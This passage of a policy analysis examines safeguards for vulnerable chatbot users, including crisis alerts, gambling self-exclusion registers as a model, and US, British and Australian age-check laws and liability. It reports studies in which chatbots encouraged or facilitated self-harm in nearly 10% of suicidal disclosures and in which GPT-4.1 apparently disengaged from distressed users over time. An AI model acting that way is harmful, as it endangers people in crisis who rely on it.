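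3. Trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It contains no details or transcript of the chat.

Unlike an alert to a parent, the message goes to someone the user has chosen. ChatGPT also warns the user before anyone else learns of the conversation. But the most isolated users may have nobody to name, and the feature covers self-harm, not delusions or dependence. Users can also remove their contact at any time, even during a crisis.

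The one-hour target would also be hard to meet at scale. If 1% of a billion users named a contact, and 0.15% of those showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, reviewers would have to assess 15,000 people's conversations that week, or about 90 an hour, day and night, not counting false alarms.

### How chatbots respond to distress over time

Most safety tests send a chatbot a prepared message and grade the reply. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) instead examined about 47,000 turns of real conversation. Users of Character.AI and Replika donated 145 of the conversations. Another 386 came from a study in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot running GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

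An AI model sorted each user message into one of five categories, including distress with an external cause, internal distress and requests for help. It sorted each reply into one of seven, such as advice, emotional validation and follow-up questions. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply, using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers the preferences that best explain observed behaviour. Overall, the estimates were close to what simple counting would have produced.

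When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely to give advice than Character.AI and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its users talk to many different characters.

GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. Its follow-up questions to users in internal distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or 25 points from the first week to the last. Replies that set a boundary, disagreed or referred the user elsewhere rose by about 4 points a week. Only 8% of that rise was real disagreement with the user, and almost all the rest was boundary-setting and referral.

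Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement from people in distress. Whether they are right depends on how follow-up questions affect those people. They value such questions because they can keep someone working through a problem instead of brooding on it, whereas JCOTS lists them among the tactics that keep people talking for longer than they intended. The audit did not assess whether the replies helped, so it could not settle the disagreement. It does show a weakness in counting only referrals, since a regulator who did so would have judged GPT-4.1 safer in the fourth week than in the first.

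The comparison between products is less reliable than the change over time. The Character.AI and Replika users chose which conversations to donate, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study that used the plain model without ChatGPT's other safeguards. All three products may behave differently now.

Other studies have found more obvious failures. JCOTS describes a 2026 study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. The researchers chose these people because they reported harm, so the rates don't apply to users in general. In a separate test involving adolescent mental health emergencies, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, while companion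 chatbots did so only 22.2% of the time.

### How Britain's gambling register works

A provider's safeguards cover only its own product, so someone who is dependent on one chatbot can move to another. Gambling regulators have faced the same problem and responded with self-exclusion registers, which list people who have asked every gambling company to turn them away.

Gamstop, Britain's self-exclusion register for online gambling, opened in 2018. Since April 2020, every online gambling company with a British licence has had to take part. People who join give their name, date of birth, email address, and current and previous postcodes, and choose to be excluded for six months, a year or five years. Gamstop does not end exclusions early. It says gambling companies have to check the register whenever someone signs up or logs in, and check existing accounts daily.

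According to the Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion with GAMSTOP*, even a minor mismatch in personal details, such as a new surname or address, may let an excluded person gamble. The Commission, which regulates the industry, makes users responsible for keeping their details up to date.

Surveys of people on registers give very different impressions of how well they work.

| Survey | People on the register who answered | Still gambling |
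|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2021 | 1,703 | 28% in some form |
| Britain, 2024 | 4,651 | 25% online, 52% in some form |
| Sweden, 2020 | About 70 | 38% had gambled while excluded |
| Sweden, during the pandemic | Not broken down here | 61% at follow-up |

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the national online self-exclusion scheme* (Clifford, Theobald and Arora, 2021), the first British evaluation, found that 82% of users had stopped or reduced their gambling and 84% felt safer. Of the 471 who still gambled, 300 did so in person and 200 on sites without a British licence, according to Focus Gaming News' *10% of Gamstop users turn to unlicensed operators during self-exclusion*. Lockdowns closed betting shops for part of this period, which may help explain why more people were gambling in some form by 2024.

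The research company Ipsos carried out the 2024 evaluation. Gamstop Group reports that Ipsos sent the survey to 175,000 users, so fewer than 3% answered, and those who did may have been doing unusually well. Neither evaluation had a comparison group, and people who sign up have already decided to change, so some would have cut down without the register. According to Credit Connect's *78% say of GAMSTOP users say it delivers results*, 48% had stopped gambling altogether.

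Sweden's self-exclusion register, Spelpaus, covers licensed gambling both online and in person. In *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion*, Håkansson and Widinghoff (2020) surveyed 997 online gamblers and found that 7% had used the register. In *A Longitudinal Study of Gambling Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden*, 80% of the people on the register had a gambling problem.

### Who gets round a register?

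In the 2024 British survey, 8% of respondents had used unlicensed sites. Gamstop contrasts this with another survey, of 100 people who used such sites, in which 67% did so to get round the register. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of everyone on the register and the second is a share of the unlicensed sites' customers, so a small minority of excluded people can make up most of those customers.

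Some unlicensed gambling sites deliberately pursue people who are excluded from licensed ones. For the Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* (2025), researchers held focus groups with seven people who had gambled on unlicensed sites while excluded. They described getting many emails, advertisements and phone calls from companies outside the exclusion scheme. The sample was small and recruited for this experience, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. But companion apps could advertise in the same way to people whom a stricter provider had turned away.

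The self-exclusion register may be least effective for the people who most need it. *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, a review of Swedish patients' records, found that patients who gambled despite being excluded were more likely to have other psychiatric conditions.

In the Gambling Commission's survey, only 38% of the 149 people whose answers indicated problem gambling had ever signed up to Gamstop.

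British charities and companies therefore combine the register with other tools. The TalkBanStop campaign offers a helpline, the Gamstop register, and free software that blocks gambling sites on the user's device, including sites the register doesn't cover. An evaluation from GamCare (2026), the charity that runs the helpline, found that people most often called the helpline first and then added the register and the software. Some younger users installed the software first.

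### When the company does the flagging

Gamblers choose whether to join Gamstop, but gambling companies have to use it. With a register that let others add people, someone would have to decide what evidence was enough, hear appeals and say when the exclusion ended. People might also hide their problems to stay off it.

Britain has a limited scheme of this kind, called GamProtect. If a customer tells a gambling company about very serious harm to their health, the company can close the account and send a flag to the other companies taking part. The flag contains no further details about the customer, according to the Gambling Commission. The trial began in February 2023 with four large companies. By the end of 2024, seven were taking part and the scheme covered almost 7,000 people.

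Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO (2023), supported the scheme with safeguards. The scheme's legal basis for sharing health data is a public-interest rule on protecting people at risk, not the customer's consent. According to Payment Expert's *Gambling firms share health not fraud* (2026), companies match a person against the list for five years at first and potentially for as long as 35, and the data then stays in an archive for seven more.

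A flag like this can reach someone who would never exclude themselves. But it depends on the customer being honest with the company, and a customer who knows the consequences may decide not to be.

### What would a register for chatbots need?

Gambling companies already have to establish who their customers are, so checking a name against a register requires little extra information. Many chatbot providers have only a user's email address, and some chatbots work without a login. Providers would have to identify every user to recognise the few on a register. This would bring back the privacy problems of identity checks for people who had never asked for protection.

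Lawmakers would also have to decide which services the register covers. Britain can list its licensed gambling companies, but it has no comparable licence that defines a chatbot provider, and the register could not reach a model running on someone's own computer. Excluding people completely from a general assistant would make little sense if they need it for work, so the register would have to cover particular features, such as romantic roleplay, and every provider would need to define them in the same way.

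A lock that the user sets on an account or device would achieve part of this without a central list. British banks, for example, let customers block gambling payments on their own cards, and most wait 48 or 72 hours before lifting the block, according to Gamstop (2024). A chatbot provider could let adults turn off romantic roleplay or limit their hours, with a similar delay before they could reverse the setting. Blocking software could apply the same kind of lock to whole companion apps. People could still open an account elsewhere, but some would welcome the obstacle, as some gamblers do.

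Voluntary locks do little for someone with dementia or in a psychotic episode, who may not recognise the danger. Banks let another person manage a customer's gambling block only if that person holds power of attorney, the legal authority to act for someone else. Chatbot providers could adopt the same rule, which would help some families without letting relatives take control of an adult's account just because they are worried.

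### Protecting adults without driving them away

Many adults would resent a company deciding that they are too fragile for a product they enjoy, and some may benefit from using it. JCOTS cites small studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, depression or anxiety over days or weeks, although in one study of chatbots built for treatment the improvement had almost vanished after three months. These are good reasons not to ban vulnerable adults from companion chatbots, but they are weaker objections to showing a crisis line, which doesn't restrict use, or to setting a default that the user can change.

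Self-exclusion is also less paternalistic than it looks, because the person chooses the restriction. In the 2021 evaluation, 71% of Gamstop's users had picked the longest period, and more than 40% wanted longer ones. One user, Deb, tried to get round her five-year exclusion, then renewed it as soon as it ended. Gamstop chose to publish her story, so it may not be typical, but it shows why someone might want a restriction they cannot lift on a bad day.

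Stigma is a stronger objection to registers and stored risk scores than to protections that apply to everyone. A label such as "possible psychosis" could embarrass someone for years if it leaked. It could also pass to a new owner, as Character.AI's risk scores might have done. A chatbot that avoids endorsing any user's delusions doesn't need to label anyone. Some safeguards need to keep records because warning signs may be spread over several conversations, but a provider could delete a flag once the concern has passed.

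People in distress may also stop confiding in a chatbot that keeps sending them elsewhere. Chu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaveladze and colleagues, which found that replies heavy with referrals made people less motivated to seek help. A provider can reduce this risk by having the chatbot continue the conversation after it gives a crisis line number. In one of OpenAI's example replies, ChatGPT suggests a crisis line to a frightened user and then asks what feels most frightening right now.

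False alarms are unavoidable when the danger is so rare, but how much harm they do depends on how the provider responds. Someone researching a novel can easily ignore a helpline number. A friend who receives a mistaken alert may be badly frightened, and a mistaken police visit could be dangerous. Providers can therefore show a helpline number even when the evidence is weak, but should have a trained person review the case before they contact anyone else.

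## Who answers when a protection fails?

Suppose the 15-year-old at the family laptop comes to harm after weeks of talking to a companion chatbot. The parent, the laptop's maker and the chatbot's provider could each blame one of the others. Newer laws settle part of that dispute in advance by specifying who has to act and what evidence of age that party may rely on.

### California: find out the age or protect everyone

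California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The text published by CalMatters (2026) puts the duty on the "operator", meaning whoever makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. Companion chatbots may include general assistants. According to *Adam's Law*, an analysis by Eichen and Leong (2026) for the law firm ZwillGen, the definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship, however the company markets it.

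From 1 January 2027, an operator must determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. From July 2027, the default settings for children turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. An operator that gives everyone these protections cannot relax the settings for a user until it actually knows that the user is an adult. Someone who uses an assistant all afternoon for work would soon have to show their age anyway, so few operators of general assistants are likely to apply the protections to everyone.

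Operators can also ban children, in which case they only have to find out users' ages and publish a short description of how they do it. They avoid the risk assessments, parental controls and audits that the law requires of operators that admit children. A company that serves teenagers carefully therefore takes on more work and more legal risk than one that shuts them out. That could encourage more bans like Character.AI's, and the record of the pornography laws suggests that some excluded teenagers would go to less careful services.

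Operators that admit children must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. They may not sell a child's personal information, but this rule came too late to cover the Character.AI auction. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, but it does not have to do both.

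SB 1119 appears to leave a gap in protections for minors. It deletes the older duties to give known minors break reminders and to keep sexually explicit material from them. The deletion seems to take effect in January 2027, but the replacements don't start until July. The duty to maintain a suicide protocol for every user continues throughout.

### When does a company legally know a user's age?

Many child-protection laws apply only if a company has "actual knowledge" that a user is a child, which gives companies a reason not to ask users' ages. California's age-signal law removes much of the advantage of not asking, because a developer that receives a user's age range from a phone is legally considered to know that range. Eichen and Leong conclude that complying with the age requirement for chatbots used through an app will largely mean receiving the signal and attaching it to the user's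 account.

The same rule can protect a provider when the signal is wrong. Suppose a teenager sets up a second-hand phone and enters their age as 30. The chatbot's app receives "18 or over", and the law treats the provider as knowing that the user is an adult. The operating system's maker is probably not liable either, because the signal law, as California passed it in 2025, does not hold a company liable for an erroneous signal if it tried in good faith to comply. The teenager gets the adult chatbot, and possibly no company has broken the law.

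The main exception is that a developer must disregard the signal if its own records contain "clear and convincing information" that the signal is wrong. If the teenager has written "I am 13" several times, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers did, a prosecutor could argue that the provider had such information. But a provider that studies its users closely will hold more evidence of this kind, so the exception could discourage the age prediction that would catch false signals. Courts could reduce that risk by ruling that a plain statement in the chat is enough, so that a provider gains little by avoiding further analysis.

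In a browser, the provider often gets no signal. SB 1119 then requires the provider to meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, under which a company must have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". The attorney general is writing the regulations that will define that standard and expects to finish them by the end of 2026. According to Eichen and Leong, the draft regulations allow facial age estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration.

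California therefore accepts a birth date typed into a phone but not one typed into a website. An adult may have to scan their face on a laptop to use a chatbot they can open on their phone without a check. A teenager who fails the laptop check can switch to a phone set up with a false age.

### Would the same signal satisfy other laws?

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a chatbot law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). It restricts 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features", including flattery, personal opinions and claims to experience human emotions. An operator may offer them only if it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a minor and doesn't actually know otherwise. An operator that doesn't check users' ages must keep the features off for everyone.

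Until the attorney general writes detailed rules, an age check in New York must reasonably guard against circumvention. Operators must offer more than one method, including at least one that does not need government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Self-declaration counts only when users say they are minors. A California-style signal of "18 or over", based on a typed birth date, would therefore probably not be enough, though a signal of "13 to 15" would at least put the operator on notice.

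Another of New York's prohibitions could interfere with safety. For minors, a chatbot may not use information about the user's mental health that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. OpenAI's "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations, seems to do that, and New York's text contains no exception for it. California's limit on memory, by contrast, exempts information needed to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general could issue rules to clarify this.

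Colorado passed two laws. The first requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods from January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). An operator that knows a user is a minor must, among other things, prevent statements that simulate emotional dependence and avoid rewards that encourage more use. According to Eichen and Leong, draft regulations suggest that mostly the same estimation techniques will satisfy Colorado and California.

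The second law, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026), creates a device signal much like California's. Once an app receives the signal, the law treats its provider as knowing the user's age range wherever that person uses the service. If a teenager's phone sends the chatbot's app a correct signal, the provider must also treat the teenager as a minor on the family laptop, as long as it can recognise the account. But the summary's deadlines indicate that the signal arrives in July 2028, about 18 months after the chatbot duties begin. Until then, providers have to find out users' ages in other ways.

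The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), the substitute text of a federal bill, would bar minors from AI companions. It would freeze every existing companion account on the day it took effect, until its owner proved they were an adult. A provider could rely on an age from an operating system or app store only if it came from a verified identity document, or use another "commercially reasonable" method. A birth date alone would not be enough. Hiring an outside company to check ages "shall not relieve" the provider of its obligations or liability.

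A typed birth date satisfies California's rule for apps, probably fails New York's and would fail the GUARD Act's. The think tank ITIF, which counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills, warns that a patchwork of different rules would complicate compliance without protecting children. State rules could still differ under the GUARD Act, because it would leave in force any state law that is at least as protective.

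Congress has been slow to agree on child-safety legislation. The House passed a package of measures on 29 June 2026, but the Senate has different versions of some of them, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, which also cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

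### Texas, Utah, Britain and Australia

The Texas and Utah laws put the first duty on the app store and the second on the developer. Utah's law, as first passed in 2025, protects a developer that relied in good faith on the store's information. Colorado's device law instead protects the operating system's maker from liability for a wrong signal. Each protection is reasonable when one company makes an honest mistake, but a legislature that adopted both could leave an injured child with nobody to sue.

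Britain's Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and for sites where users share material. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Act applies to chatbots that search the web, let users share material or produce pornography. A companion chatbot that talks to one user at a time and does none of these fell outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap for illegal content.

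In September 2025, Australia's regulator, eSafety, registered industry codes that require companion chatbots to keep sexual material and encouragement of self-harm from children. The riskiest services must also check users' ages. The codes have applied to chatbots since March 2026 and are separate from the age limit for social media accounts.

| Law | Who must act | What counts as enough | Maximum penalty | Status |
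|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119 | Chatbot operator | Phone signal in apps; a reasonable determination on the web; or child protections for all | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | Starts January 2027, most duties July 2027 |
| New York S9051-B | Chatbot operator | A reasonable age check with a choice of methods | $25,000 per violation | Starts January 2027 |
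| Colorado chatbot law | Chatbot operator | Commercially reasonable or generally accepted age estimation | $5,000 per violation in the House's version | Starts January 2027 |
| Colorado device law | Operating system, app store and app developer | A declared age, passed on and used | $2,500 per affected minor if negligent, $7,500 if intentional | Signal expected July 2028 |
| GUARD Act | Companion provider | ID, records based on ID or another commercially reasonable check | $250,000 per violation | Bill |
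| Texas app-store law | App store, then developer | Commercially reasonable check and parental consent | $10,000 per violation | In force during a legal challenge |
| Utah app-store law | App store, then developer | Similar to Texas | Lawsuits by parents, in the 2025 version | Compliance due by May 2027 |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Service provider | "Highly effective" checks for pornography | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | In force, with gaps for chatbots |
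| Australia's codes | Chatbot provider | Age checks suited to the risk | A$49.5 million at registration | In force since March 2026 |

The penalties are hard to compare because the laws count violations differently. According to Bill Sponsor (2026), a site that tracks legislation, the version of Colorado's chatbot bill that the House sent to the Senate set a $5,000 penalty and treated every unlawful reply as a separate violation, so one conversation with 200 such replies could lead to $1 million in penalties. Under California's law, a negligent operator would owe $5,000 for the same conversation for each section it broke, or perhaps $5,000 in all. New York's text doesn't define what counts as a single violation.

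These laws lead to very different answers for the family laptop. In California and New York, a provider that simply accepted the teenager's false birth date would probably be in breach. Texas's app-store law would not apply, because nobody downloaded an app. The GUARD Act would require the provider to verify the user's age, but if the teenager used an account on which the parent had already passed the check, the provider might have done everything the law required.

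### Who wants the duty to fall on whom?

The companies involved generally prefer laws that give the main duty to someone else. Winecoff and Cooper attribute lawmakers' interest in app stores and operating systems to sustained lobbying by service providers, above all Meta. Meta runs social networks and a chatbot but neither of the main phone app stores, so a store-level check would move much of the cost, and possibly the blame, to Apple and Google. A reasonable argument for such a check is that parents would answer one question in one place instead of dealing with every app separately.

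Aylo, which owns Pornhub, has likewise asked Apple, Google and Microsoft to put age checks on devices. The search data from American states suggest that it loses visitors to sites that ignore the law, and a check on the device could affect those sites too. A chatbot provider that obeyed a strict law while smaller competitors ignored it would have the same complaint.

Apple opposed the Texas law, arguing that it would make everyone hand over sensitive information to download any app, even one for checking the weather. Apple prefers to offer developers a user's age range and leave the protections to them. This limits the data Apple collects and its responsibility for what happens inside other companies' apps.

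Google is on both sides of the argument over where to check age, because it supplies an operating system and an app store as well as a chatbot. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google has been pushing for loopholes in the state laws it helps to write, and that technology companies want wording that exempts some of their key products. These exemptions matter at least as much as where age is checked, because a provider has no duty under a chatbot law for a product that falls outside the law's definition of a chatbot.

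New York's definition is very broad, with exceptions mainly for narrow tools, such as those for customer service, and for businesses' internal systems. The Business Council of New York State objected that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Common Sense Media called the bill a huge victory for families. The Council, which represents businesses that would have to comply, exaggerates, because a provider may still serve minors with the listed features turned off. But a chatbot that never flatters anyone or expresses an opinion may be hard to build, and a cautious provider could decide that banning minors is safer.

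AVPA, the age-checking companies' trade association, favours combining several layers of checks, which would also increase its members' sales. EFF opposes mandatory age checks wherever they sit, because they all make adults give something up to read or speak freely. EFF sells no competing product, but its position leaves open how a provider should recognise the teenagers who need different treatment.

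Winecoff and Cooper would make the app's developer answerable and limit the operating system to sending a signal. They would let the developer choose its source of age information, because a law that prescribes one source gives companies little reason to develop a better one. To spare small developers, they would consider limiting the duty to services that are very large or especially risky. They also criticise bills in New York and Illinois that give phone makers, operating systems and app stores identical duties. When three companies fill those roles for one phone, each could send a different age for the same user, and it would be unclear which company was responsible for getting it right.

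Their proposal fits chatbots well because the provider controls the replies, but it fits less well when the provider is a small foreign company that American prosecutors cannot easily reach. The strongest practical reason to keep some duty on app stores is that they could at least remove such a company's app.

### Do two controls protect better than one?

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users under 18 and two ways to recognise them, a phone signal and its own age prediction. Each misses 30% of minors. The provider turns on teen protections if either indicates a minor, so a teenager gets the adult version only when both fail.

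If each control misses 30% of minors and the failures are independent, both controls miss 9%. But the same parent may defeat both, by entering a false age on the phone and then helping the child pass a face or document check. If such parents defeat both controls for 20% of minors and the remaining failures are independent, both controls miss about 21%.

| Controls | Share of minors missed | Minors missed |
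|---|---|---|
| One control | 30% | 3 million |
| Two, with independent failures | 9% | 0.9 million |
| Two, with a helpful parent defeating both for 20% of minors | 21% | 2.1 million |
| Two that always fail together | 30% | 3 million |

The benefit of a second control therefore depends on whether it uses different evidence. A document check adds little to a phone's age signal if the same parent supplies both. Age prediction probably adds more, because a parent who lies about a child's age during setup doesn't change how the child writes. It adds less when parent and child share an account.

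Legal rules can also reduce the gain from combining controls. Suppose California's phone signal misses 30% of minors and age prediction correctly flags 70% of those, but the evidence is clear and convincing enough to override the signal for only half of the minors flagged. The combined miss rate is then 19.5% instead of 9%, even though the two controls fail independently. A provider could avoid the problem by giving milder protections to users it only suspects are minors, if courts accept that the rule on signals allows this.

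Adding a second layer wrongly restricts more adults. If each control wrongly restricts 5% of 90 million adults, one control restricts 4.5 million people. Two controls restrict about 8.8 million if their errors are independent, and 9 million if they never wrongly restrict the same adult.

A second control may also make a company less careful with the first. A provider that expects the phone to catch most teenagers might raise its threshold to reduce complaints from adults. If its classifier then missed 60% of minors instead of 30%, the combined miss rate would double from 9% to 18%, even if the two controls failed independently. The two together would still miss fewer minors than either alone, but each company could blame the other for those they missed.

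Layered controls can still leave responsibility clear. The GUARD Act would keep the provider liable when an outside checker makes the error. New York's law voids contract terms that shift liability to people in exchange for access to the product, and lets a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying. The provider can then use its contract with a careless supplier to recover money, and the injured family does not have to find out which company's software failed.

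### What have courts allowed?

American laws on age checks have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects speech. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult entertainment industry, had challenged the law.

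Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep such material from children and may therefore require proof of age. The Court considered the burden on adults incidental, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent for strict scrutiny, because the law placed a content-based restriction on speech that adults have a right to see. Strict scrutiny would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

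The decision helps states defend age checks on chatbots that produce sexual material. It gives much less support to rules about flattery, opinions or emotional language, because these are not obscene for children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let states create new categories of speech that are off-limits only to children. Companies challenging New York's law would probably rely on that case. New York could answer that it is regulating how a product behaves, since no human is trying to express the chatbot's opinions.

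One federal judge in Florida has shown some sympathy for that answer. In May 2025 she let most of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also let claims proceed against Google, which Garcia accused of contributing to the technology. The case settled, so no higher court reviewed either point.

App-store laws raise a different difficulty because they cover every kind of app. Under the Texas law, for example, a 17-year-old needs a parent's permission to download a newspaper's app. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, comparing it to requiring every bookshop to check every customer's age at the door. Texas can enforce it for now. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, but it did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

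SB 1119 takes its web standard from a California social media law that has also been challenged in court. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of that law in place but did not rule on its age checks, because they had not yet started. If a court later strikes down the age checks, SB 1119's rule for browsers will lose its definition of what is good enough. The rest of SB 1119 could survive because the legislature made its provisions severable, and an operator could still choose to protect everyone.

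### Finding out what failed, and getting a remedy

A 2026 review of 85 publications found that they rarely tied a failure to a responsible party or a remedy. SB 1119 does both to some extent. It names the operator as the responsible party, and it lets a child who suffers actual harm sue for damages if the operator broke the rules on crisis protocols, default settings or dangerous replies. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000.

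But the child's right to sue does not extend to the duty to determine age, which only public prosecutors can enforce directly. If the operator mistook a 15-year-old for a 30-year-old and so applied none of the protections, the family would have to argue that the rules for "child users" still covered the child. The definition of a child depends on real age, which helps the family, but the operator would argue that it relied on the age signal. A court will probably have to decide.

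Evidence is another obstacle, since the provider holds the conversations. If an operator has alerted a parent, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the chatbot, SB 1119 requires it to keep for at least three years any records that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. This should help families, though with some loss of privacy. It doesn't help if the operator failed to notice the danger and nobody told it what had happened.

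The law also requires independent audits every two years, with the first due by 2029, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI, whose platform sold for a little over $32 million, would very probably have qualified, so the rule may miss the kind of specialised companion company that prompted much of the legislation.

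Earlier, tougher drafts of SB 1119 allowed punitive damages, required auditors to send their reports to the attorney general, and had the attorney general publish an annual report on the results. Under the final version, the attorney general receives a summary and can ask for the full report only "for cause". The public gets a shorter summary on the operator's website. Families can still seek punitive damages under ordinary negligence or product liability law, because SB 1119 leaves other remedies intact.

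New York relies entirely on its attorney general for enforcement. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that penalties can include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. The law's text also allows the destruction of algorithms trained on data the company obtained unlawfully. It defines "responsible party" to include individuals who control a company's compliance but never uses the term again, so it is unclear whether executives could be held personally liable.

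These powers matter only if officials use them. In *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the Colorado Legislative Council Staff projected that the state's chatbot law would add minimal work for the state. An agency with little extra work planned is unlikely to open many investigations of its own and will depend on complaints from parents, who may not know what age is on file for their child's account.
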